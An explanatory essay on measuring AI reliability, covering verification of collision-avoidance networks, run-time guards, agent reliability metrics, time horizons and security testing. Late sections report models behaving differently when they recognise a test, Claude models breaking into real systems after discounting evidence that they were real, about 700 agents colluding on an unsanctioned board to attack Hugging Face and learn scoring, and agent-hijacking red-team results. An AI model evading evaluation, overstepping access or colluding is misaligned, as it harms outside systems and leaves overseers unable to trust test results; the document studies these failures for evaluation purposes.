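Researchers have since applied such methods to other safety-critical systems. By 2025, the problems in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification programs, included image-recognition networks with millions of adjustable weights. But the programs can usually prove only much narrower properties of an image network. A typical result is that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular photograph will alter the network's answer.

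The main obstacle is describing the region of inputs that a proof should cover. An ACAS Xu network receives each encounter as five numbers, which give the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the aircraft, so an engineer can easily specify "every aircraft approaching from the left within two miles". No such description exists for images of a pedestrian, so a proof about small changes to 10,000 photographs still leaves out almost every scene a car will meet.

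The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on a draft from the agency. EASA wants developers to state an operating envelope and add protection for the remaining uncertainty.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a network applies to the inputs it receives, which may be wrong. Suppose another aircraft is 100 feet below, but an altimeter error makes it appear to be 100 feet above. The network advises a descent, towards it. This still satisfies the property "go up if the other aircraft is below", because the input places that aircraft above. ACAS X reduces this danger by weighing several possible positions for the other aircraft, but someone still has to estimate how large the sensor errors can be.

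The property itself may also be wrong, even if it sounds as obvious as "always give an instruction when a collision is imminent." In a simplified version of the ACAS X table that Katz and colleagues describe, the best choice in some of the most dangerous situations is to give no instruction, because neither a climb nor a descent could prevent the collision. When two aircraft are at almost the same height but still some way apart, the best choice can be to wait until it is clear which will be higher. A verification program would report both choices as violations, and an engineer who trusted the requirement might make the system worse by "correcting" them.

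A system can be proved to meet its specification and still not prevent an accident. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended, and see the accident as a reason to develop ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X that covers helicopters.

### A simple guard over a complex controller

If nobody can prove that a complex AI is safe, engineers can limit its actions. A *run-time guard* is a simpler, separate mechanism that checks the AI's actions and overrides any that break a set limit. For example, an AI might choose a drone's route while a guard calculates whether the drone can still climb over the ground ahead. The AI flies the drone until that margin is almost gone, and then the guard takes control and climbs.

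The guard doesn't have to assess whether the route is good, so engineers can keep it simple enough to check thoroughly. But it has to act while an escape is still possible, so it needs an accurate prediction of how the aircraft will climb and a reliable rule for when to take over.

As with the chemical plant's AI and relief valve, the benefit depends on how often the AI and the guard fail together. Suppose each fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if the guard fails in 10% of the cases where the AI fails, both fail on one demand in 10,000 (1/1,000 × 1/10), which is 100 times as often.

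An ordinary test of the guard can easily miss this. In both examples, the guard fails 1,000 times in a million demands. The examples differ only in how many of those failures coincide with a failure of the AI, about one in the first and 100 in the second.

Engineers therefore have to test the guard on demands where the AI fails. By the rule of three, the guard would have to handle 3,000 of these in a row to show that it misses no more than one in 1,000. Waiting for the AI to fail naturally would take three million demands, the same number needed to test the AI and guard together for a limit of one in a million. A guard makes the evidence easier to collect only if engineers can provoke the AI's failures or have good reason, such as separate sensors, to think that the two share no weakness.

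A guard can also cause harm by intervening when the AI was right. If it forces an unnecessary sudden manoeuvre on one demand in 100, and one in 1,000 of these manoeuvres causes an accident, the guard adds one accident per 100,000 demands. This is ten times the rate of one in a million that an independent guard seemed to offer.

### Auto GCAS and its priorities

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea to a human pilot by taking control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. Violent manoeuvres can make a pilot faint or become disoriented, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force figures that 75% of F-16 pilot deaths came from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground.

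The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes a project to build open-source versions, gives its three requirements in order of priority:

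1. **Do no harm.** If the system can't confirm that its sensor readings are correct, it switches itself off.
2. **Do not interfere.** It leaves the pilot alone unless a collision is imminent.
3. **Avoid ground collisions.**

The system's purpose, preventing crashes, ranks last because pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, and it then protects nobody. Suppose one design prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, but a fifth of pilots find it annoying and switch it off, while another prevents 90% and every pilot leaves it on. If the pilots who switch the first design off face the same danger as those who leave it on, it prevents only 78% of crashes overall. This ordering also means that the system will, by design, fail to prevent some crashes, so an evaluator should count the times it switched itself off as well as its failed recovery attempts.

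Lockheed Martin counts 12 saves since late 2014, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. In one, a student fainted during training. The system began the recovery, and the student woke up and helped complete it. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the F-16 had no accidents of this kind in more than eight years after the system was installed.

These results are much stronger evidence that the system saves lives than that it has any particular level of reliability. Even if the 12 saves were the only times the system was needed, they would establish with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 22% of such cases. Some of the pilots might also have recovered without help.

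### A version for small aircraft

Small private aircraft could benefit even more, since their pilots have far more accidents than airline crews. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such a system could prevent up to a quarter of fatal accidents in US general aviation, or nearly 100 deaths a year. The study, sponsored by the FAA, evaluated a version that NASA had designed. A small aircraft can't climb as steeply as a fighter, so the system chooses between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

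The researchers measured misses and false alarms separately. To measure misses, they simulated a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft, in more than 60,000 randomly generated situations. The system prevented a crash in 98.45% of them. Its success rate was lowest, at 96.61%, when it chose a left turn. Another test showed that this was because it predicted the aircraft's path less accurately in left turns. Many of the crashes happened in steep mountains or at speeds so low that the aircraft could barely stay in the air.

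To measure false alarms, they replayed more than 8,000 real Cessna flights near Van Nuys airport in California. The system would have taken control needlessly at least once in 34.05% of flights, mostly close to an airport, because it often failed to recognise that an aircraft was descending to land. Over 2,700 flights were affected in about 3,000 hours, so a pilot could expect nearly one needless intervention an hour. Some would come during landing practice, when a sudden climb could itself be dangerous.

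The percentage from the real flights reflects roughly what pilots in that area would experience. The 98.45% from simulation does not predict the share of real crashes the system would prevent, because the simulated situations, unlike EUROCONTROL's, did not come from a model of how often each one occurs. If real accidents happen mostly in the mountains at low speed, the true share could be considerably lower.

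This version was not ready by Auto GCAS's priorities, because it met the third requirement well but failed the second. Hook and colleagues recommend further tuning to reduce the false alarms. They found the problem, without putting any pilot at risk, because they tested the system on ordinary flights as well as emergencies. Testing only impending crashes would have produced the same 98.45% but missed the false alarms, the fault most likely to make pilots switch the system off.

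### Europe's proposals for advanced automation

European regulators are now writing rules for learned systems in aviation. EASA (2026) sorts them into three levels, above a Level 0 for software that processes information in the background and has no link to decisions:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Helps someone understand a situation or decide | Make the decision |
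| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically | Oversee the AI |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates largely by itself | Intervene rarely in real time, or not at all |

Delegated decisions therefore begin at Level 2.

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, but not reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the specifications to the rules for each part of aviation.

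EASA published a separate concept paper on Level 3 on June 3, 2026, and invited comments until August 12. The paper is non-binding guidance for discussion and also covers reinforcement learning. At Level 3, the human user may be at a remote location or absent (EASA, 2026).

The blog post by mefby describes two ways the concept paper would keep such systems under control. Under "remote oversight", a person steps in when the system raises an alert, which works only if the system detects the problem. Under "delegated oversight", an independent system monitors the AI in place of a human. This is close to a run-time guard and raises the same question of how often the guard and the AI would fail together.

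The paper also proposes credit for a "net safety benefit". If an AI demonstrably makes flying safer overall, its developer could meet an assurance standard one level lower than otherwise required, except where a failure could be catastrophic. This brings some of the comparative rule into a field that has mostly used fixed limits. EASA maintains that AI cannot lower safety expectations, and the exception for catastrophic failures helps protect that principle. But for a new system, much of the evidence of a benefit would probably have to come from simulation. If the encounter model left out a dangerous situation, the AI could look safer than it is and so be subject to fewer of the checks that might have revealed the mistake.

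## Measuring the reliability of language-model agents

A *language-model agent* receives ordinary text and can take any action that its software tools allow, whereas a collision-avoidance network receives five numbers and chooses among a handful of manoeuvres. The agent runs a language model in a loop. The model takes in the situation, calls a tool such as a database search, and uses the result to pick the next step, until it marks the task as finished. No encounter model exists for everything people might ask such an agent to do, so evaluators give it a fixed set of tasks, called a *benchmark*, and usually report the share it completes.

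That share leaves out much of what an owner needs to know before letting the agent act alone. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine an airline's agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. They propose twelve metrics to measure this inconsistency and other weaknesses, grouped under four headings taken from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

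### The twelve metrics

| Heading | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the agent uses the same kinds of action each time |
| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | How much the cost and time vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools time out or return errors |
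| | Environment | Success when data formats or tool names change |
| | Prompt | Success when someone rewords the instruction |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | How far confidence is from the actual result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
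| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they happen |

Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For outcome consistency, evaluators run every task several times and calculate p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

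Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task:

1. Its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.
2. Its chance of passing five runs in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%.
3. Its chance of passing at least one run in five is 99.999%.

The third figure applies when a programmer asks for five attempts and keeps the best one. The second figure matters more for delegated decisions, because nobody is there to discard the bad attempts.

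Suppose another agent always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 10. Its accuracy is also 90%, but its consistency is 1, so its owner can find the 10 tasks and give them to someone else. The first agent's owner can't do this, because that agent may fail any task on any day.

Agents look more consistent than they are when each task is run only five times, because short streaks of the same result happen by chance. The measured consistency score averages 0.2 plus 0.8 times the true score. An agent with a true score of 0.64 will average about 0.71, and one that succeeds at random half the time will average 0.2 instead of 0. The ranking of agents should stay the same, but the differences between their scores shrink by a fifth.

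Two more metrics compare the mix and the order of the actions an agent takes across runs. If an agent looks up a booking, checks the policy and issues a refund on one run, then swaps the first two steps on the next, the mix is identical and scores 1. The order scores 1/3, because turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits. An agent that keeps changing the order of its actions is harder to audit, even when it reaches the right result. Another metric, resource consistency, falls as resource use varies more from run to run.

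The robustness metrics are ratios. If an agent completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% when its tools sometimes fail, its fault robustness is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A robust agent might retry a search that timed out, while a brittle one might take the error to mean there were no results.

To measure predictability, evaluators ask the agent how confident it is in each result. The Brier score used here is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and always states 90% confidence has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.91, but its confidence can't be used to predict which tasks it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues summarise predictability with the Brier score alone, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can recognise its own failures. Discrimination, the share of success–failure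 pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, is a better measure of that ability.

The two safety metrics combine into a single score:

*safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)*

A violation of low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks. Most airlines would surely prefer the agent with more frequent minor violations to one that leaks customers' data once in 100 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three headings, because an average would hide rare disasters.

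### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. In the other, τ-bench, the agent works in an airline's customer service and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. The procedure for each model was as follows:

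1. Run every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the team turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words.
2. Repeat the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction.
3. Repeat them with simulated tool failures, injected with a probability of 20%.
4. Repeat them with different data formats and tool names.
5. Ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded.
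6. Have a language model read the record of each run, look for broken rules and grade their severity.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved slightly while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, perhaps because open-ended tasks can fail in more ways.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, though their reliability again improved less than their accuracy.

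Most agents handled tool failures and format changes well. Rewording caused more trouble, and some models failed when a request like "cancel my subscription" became "end my plan." This is a problem for a system like Doctronic's, because two patients may describe the same side effect in different words.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A model's confidence can therefore match its average success rate more closely without becoming better at distinguishing the tasks it fails from those it completes.

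The most encouraging results were on safety. On τ-bench, the researchers looked for unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, missing identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get around the airline's policy. Recent models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common problem.

A benchmark of 26 tasks, each run five times, is too small to show that severe violations are very rare. By the rule of three, a model with no severe violations in 130 independent runs could still commit them in up to 2.3% of runs. If the five runs of each task nearly repeat one another, there are effectively only 26 independent runs, and the limit rises to about 11%. That is too high even for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level.

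Errors in the answer key can also affect measured reliability. Agents looked less accurate and more overconfident on the full set of 50 airline tasks than on the set without the faulty tasks, partly because some confident, correct solutions were marked wrong. Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability and safety scores for almost all agents, but did not reliably improve consistency or robustness.

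Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that the language model they used to judge violations may be unreliable. Turning off randomness may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in use. They also ran each benchmark with only one *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages the loop. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that a test result applies to the whole configuration, including the model, the software around it and its surroundings. A company that changes its agent's tools or permissions can't assume that the old result still applies, just as it couldn't after changing the model.

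### Whether more capability will close the gap

An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, and it can correctly report 100% confidence every time. Some people therefore think separate reliability metrics are redundant, because enough progress in accuracy would also fix the other reliability problems.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at the limit, and that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. They expect agents to remain far from it because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Until agents reach that limit, two with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how safely someone can use them, as with the two 90% agents above.

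The reply is convincing for general-purpose agents but weaker for an agent with one fixed job. Renewing prescriptions doesn't become harder every year just because benchmarks do, so a stronger model might bring failures in that job close to zero. But a fixed job can require a very low failure rate. The owner of the chemical plant needed at most two misses in 1,000, and a benchmark with 26 tasks can't distinguish an agent that meets that limit from one that fails 20 times as often.

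The models in this experiment are also no longer the strongest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on real work from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The test measured the quality of the work rather than its consistency, so it doesn't repeat the earlier experiment, but it suggests that the strongest models of late 2026 are still far from the level of capability at which reliability would follow automatically.

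### Time horizons

Another widely used measure describes how difficult a task an agent can complete. Kwa and colleagues (2025), researchers at the nonprofit evaluator METR, defined an agent's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to find it:

1. Have skilled people do each task, and average the times of those who succeed.
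2. Run the agent on each task six times and score the results automatically.
3. Fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. Read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for the *80% time horizon*.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent can safely work alone. Agents often finish several times faster than people.

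Time horizons have grown very quickly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's 50% horizon as four minutes. In 2025, GPT-5 reached a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports on METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal, the update found that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

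The trend is clearer than any single measurement. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the benchmark had few tasks hard enough for the model. METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates.

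Time horizon estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

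### Clean tasks and real work

METR's original tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a program can check. Agents do worse when the work is messier. In one of the newer tasks, METR asked models to design evaluations it could use in its own research, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough, according to Faisal.

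In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents independently completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that success ranged from 79% for checking training runs to 25% for some complex programming. An average over both kinds of work would be a poor basis for deciding which to delegate.

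*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios are less precise than they look, because the longer horizons are Naam's conversions from a general index of capability rather than METR measurements. Some of the workplace tasks may also be impossible for anyone. Even so, a gap this large is a strong reason to test an agent on the job it will do, with the messy instructions it will receive.

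### From half the time to 99% of the time

A 50% success rate is far too low for most high-consequence systems. Toby Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) proposes a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. Ord's model assumes a *constant hazard*, meaning that the agent has the same chance of making a mistake that ruins the task for each minute the task would take a human. The probability of success then falls exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. If that horizon is h, the agent completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h), so it completes a quarter of tasks of length 2h and an eighth of those of length 3h.

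Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate q:

*t = h × ln(q) / ln(0.5)*

For an agent with a 50% horizon of one 40-hour week, the results are:

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 13 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 6 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 3.5 minutes |

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a week of work would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half an hour, and would reach the 99.8% that the plant's owner required only on tasks of seven minutes. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months and the ratio between them stayed the same, the 99% horizon would reach the present 50% horizon after about six doublings, or 22 months.

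Newer measurements fit the constant-hazard model only roughly. Based on GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the measured value was 25. For OpenAI's older o3, it predicts 30 minutes, and the measured value was 20. Both agents' success rates fell to 80% on shorter tasks than the model predicts.

Repeated runs more directly contradict the model in which every task of the same length carries the same risk. Under that model, GPT-5 would get the same result in all six runs on only about 3% to 7% of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long. In METR's results, it passed all six runs on about a third of these tasks and failed all six on another third. Its success therefore depended mostly on which task it was given rather than on when it happened to make a mistake.

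This also explains why the measured 80% horizons are so short. Among tasks of equal length, only some contain an obstacle the agent can't handle. These obstacles cause failures even on short tasks, which lowers the 80% horizon, but the agent can still solve long tasks without them, which keeps the 50% horizon up.

The time a task takes a human may not be a good measure of its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, allowing for a curved relation between human time and difficulty. They found that difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes. By contrast, under a constant hazard, an agent that completed 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 21% of 30-minute ones (0.9¹⁵). They also concluded that raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold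 increases.

Estimates of 99% horizons depend heavily on the choice of curve. GPT-5's is two minutes under the constant-hazard model, but about half a minute on a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons. The same kind of curve gives o3 a slightly longer 99% horizon than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 did better at both of the success rates METR measured. This is almost certainly an artefact of extending the curves too far.

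METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If 2% of the tasks had a faulty answer key, even a perfect agent might not reach 99%. Ord's ratio of 1/70 is still a useful warning that the tasks an agent completes dependably are much shorter than those it completes half the time, but it isn't a suitable basis for setting an agent's authority. Evaluators need many trials of the particular decision to do that.

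### Confidence and the option to decline

An agent doesn't have to be right every time if it can recognise the cases it is likely to get wrong and pass them to a person. Suppose an AI receives 1,000 requests for prescription renewals and would decide 900 of them correctly. Its owner tells it to hand over the 150 it is least confident about. If these include 95 of the 100 errors, the AI decides the other 850 and gets five wrong, an error rate of 0.6%. But if its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 150 will include only about 15 errors, and it will still get about 10% of the remaining cases wrong.

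This is why discrimination matters so much for delegation. Calibration matters for choosing the threshold. It makes sense for the AI to act alone only when

*(1 − confidence) × loss from a wrong decision < cost of handing the case over*

If a wrong renewal is 100 times as bad as handing the decision to a person, the AI should act only when it is more than 99% confident. If it is right only 95% of the time when it states 99% confidence, the average loss from acting in those cases is five times the loss from asking a person.

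Some leading models guess far more readily than others when they don't know. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other three in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026):

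| Model | Share of these questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These error rates cover only the questions that a model does not answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the first answers 59% of the rest wrongly and declines the others, it gives 236 wrong answers and declines 164 times. If the second answers only 4% of the rest wrongly, it gives 16 wrong answers and declines 384 times. The two models are equally accurate, but the second would be much safer to let decide on its own when someone else can take over the decisions it declines.

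A model could also score 0% by declining every question, so an evaluator has to count the correct answers too. In a safety decision, declining may be no safer than guessing. A renewal can wait for a doctor, but a driverless car that declines to decide whether to brake in effect chooses not to brake. Performance on factual questions only partly predicts how an agent will behave, because an agent can know every relevant fact and still misread a tool's output or act on the wrong record.

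### When a model recognises the test

All these measurements depend on an agent behaving in a test as it would in use. Capable models sometimes recognise a test from its artificial details, and may then behave differently. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor did.

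A measured failure rate can be much too low if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent breaks a safety rule once in 100 tasks when it thinks the situation is real, but only once in 10,000 when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about one in 900, which is about a ninth of the rate in use. Running more tests of the same kind would make the evaluator more confident in this figure without correcting the error.

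An agent may show signs of recognising a test without changing its behaviour. Evaluators can check whether its behaviour changed by comparing results from tests with and without the details that make them seem artificial, or by comparing test results with records from real use. The second comparison is more convincing, but it is only possible once the agent is in use.

In 2026, AI models caused real harm by treating real systems as simulated ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found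 no attempt at concealment.

The false instruction and the faulty configuration were human errors, which partly excuses the models. But an agent in ordinary use can also receive false information about its situation. Hospitals and power stations run drills, for example, and an agent that too readily assumes an alarm is a drill will miss a real emergency. A useful test would therefore give the agent mixed evidence about whether its surroundings are real and count how often it stops to ask before doing something it can't undo.

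The four incidents show that testing a capable agent can itself be dangerous. Telling the agent that nothing is real removes one reason for it to be careful, so the isolation has to work even if the agent behaves badly. People outside Anthropic can't tell from these incidents how many tests ran without trouble, so they can't calculate a failure rate.

Agents can also undermine a test by working together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

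Even without the break-in, this is a serious problem for an evaluator who wants to estimate a failure rate. If the agents share information, one agent's discovery can change the behaviour of hundreds of others, and 1,200 runs without a failure may provide little more evidence than one. An agent that knows how its work will be scored may also try to raise its score instead of doing the task. METR searches the records of its time-horizon tests for such behaviour, with software and by hand, and people review suspicious runs before it publishes a result.

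## Security decisions, where an opponent chooses the inputs

People who attack a security system look for inputs it handles badly and then use them repeatedly, whereas a driverless car meets difficult scenes only as often as they occur on the road. A failure rate measured on ordinary inputs therefore doesn't predict how often a security system will fail under attack, however many tests support it.

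Suppose a system stops 999 of every 1,000 attacks in a collection of past cases. An opponent keeps trying new variations, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of getting through. The opponent has a 95% chance of finding one that works within 3,000 attempts, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. If the opponent then uses only that variation, the system may fail every time until someone repairs it, so its failure rate could rise from 0.1% to 100% without any change to the software.

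The number of attempts matters as much as the chance of success on each. If every failed attempt gives the defenders a 50% chance of detecting the opponent and permanently blocking them, the opponent's chance of ever succeeding is only about 0.2%. Pan and colleagues count adversarial conditions as part of a system's operating envelope. For a security system, that means stating what the opponent knows, what they can change and how many times they can try.

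### Fixed and adaptive tests

An *average-case* measure weights each input by how often it occurs. If input x occurs with probability P(x) and makes the system fail with probability f(x), the average-case failure rate is the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all inputs. A *worst-case* measure is the largest f(x) among the inputs an opponent could produce. In the example above, the average is 0.1% and the worst case is 100%.

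Testers usually can't calculate the worst case for a large AI, so they have to search for it. A search gives only a lower limit. If a team finds an attack that works 80% of the time, the worst-case success rate for attacks is at least 80%, but a better team might find an attack that always works.

A fixed test replays known attacks, while in an adaptive test people study the particular system and adjust their attacks to what they learn. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how far the results can differ. CAISI studied *agent hijacking*, in which an outsider gets an agent to follow the outsider's instructions instead of its owner's. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

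The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on one random set of tasks and tried them on a separate set, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so their success was not limited to a few tasks. The model is long out of date, and the 81% is not evidence about current agents. But a buyer who had seen only the results for existing attacks would have thought the best attack was about seven times less successful than it was.

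Attackers also succeed more often when they can repeat an attack. CAISI repeated attacks aimed at five harmful tasks 25 times each, and average success rose from 57% to 80%. VentureBeat reported similar figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% for a single attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, however, all 200 attempts failed.

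If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough for a 79% chance of at least one success. It took far more, probably because attempts almost always fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the risk of a long campaign from the success rate of a single attempt, and can measure it reliably only by running the campaign.

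CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, though some much more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A test built from attacks that worked on a weak model would therefore make a robust one look safer than it is.

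These results matter for automated defence because a security agent can't avoid its opponents' material. Examining suspicious files and messages is its job.

### Why most alarms can be false

Attacks are rare among the events that a security system checks, and this makes it hard to act on alarms automatically. Suppose one event in 100,000 is an attack. A detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary events. In 10 million events:

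1. There are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them.
2. There are 9,999,900 ordinary events, which set off about 10,000 false alarms.
3. Of the 10,099 alarms, 99 are real, or about 1%.

In general, if b is the share of events that are attacks (the *base rate*), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

*share of alarms that are real = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]*

Even if this detector caught every attack, the result would barely change, because the false alarms come from ordinary events. Microsoft says Defender maintains 99% precision, meaning that 99% of its alarms are real. To match that, this detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 10 million, 10,000 times lower than it is now.

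*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulates a large company, modelled on Google's published infrastructure, that records 415,040 events a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give its analysts about 415 false alarms a day. Rules that check each event separately found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1%.

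A better method combined weak signs of trouble across linked people, machines and programs. It found 65% of attacks with at most one false alarm a day. This is a best case, because the simulated company recorded everything the method needed. On a real set of login records, Canale's methods only once found the attackers within the limit of ten false alarms a day.

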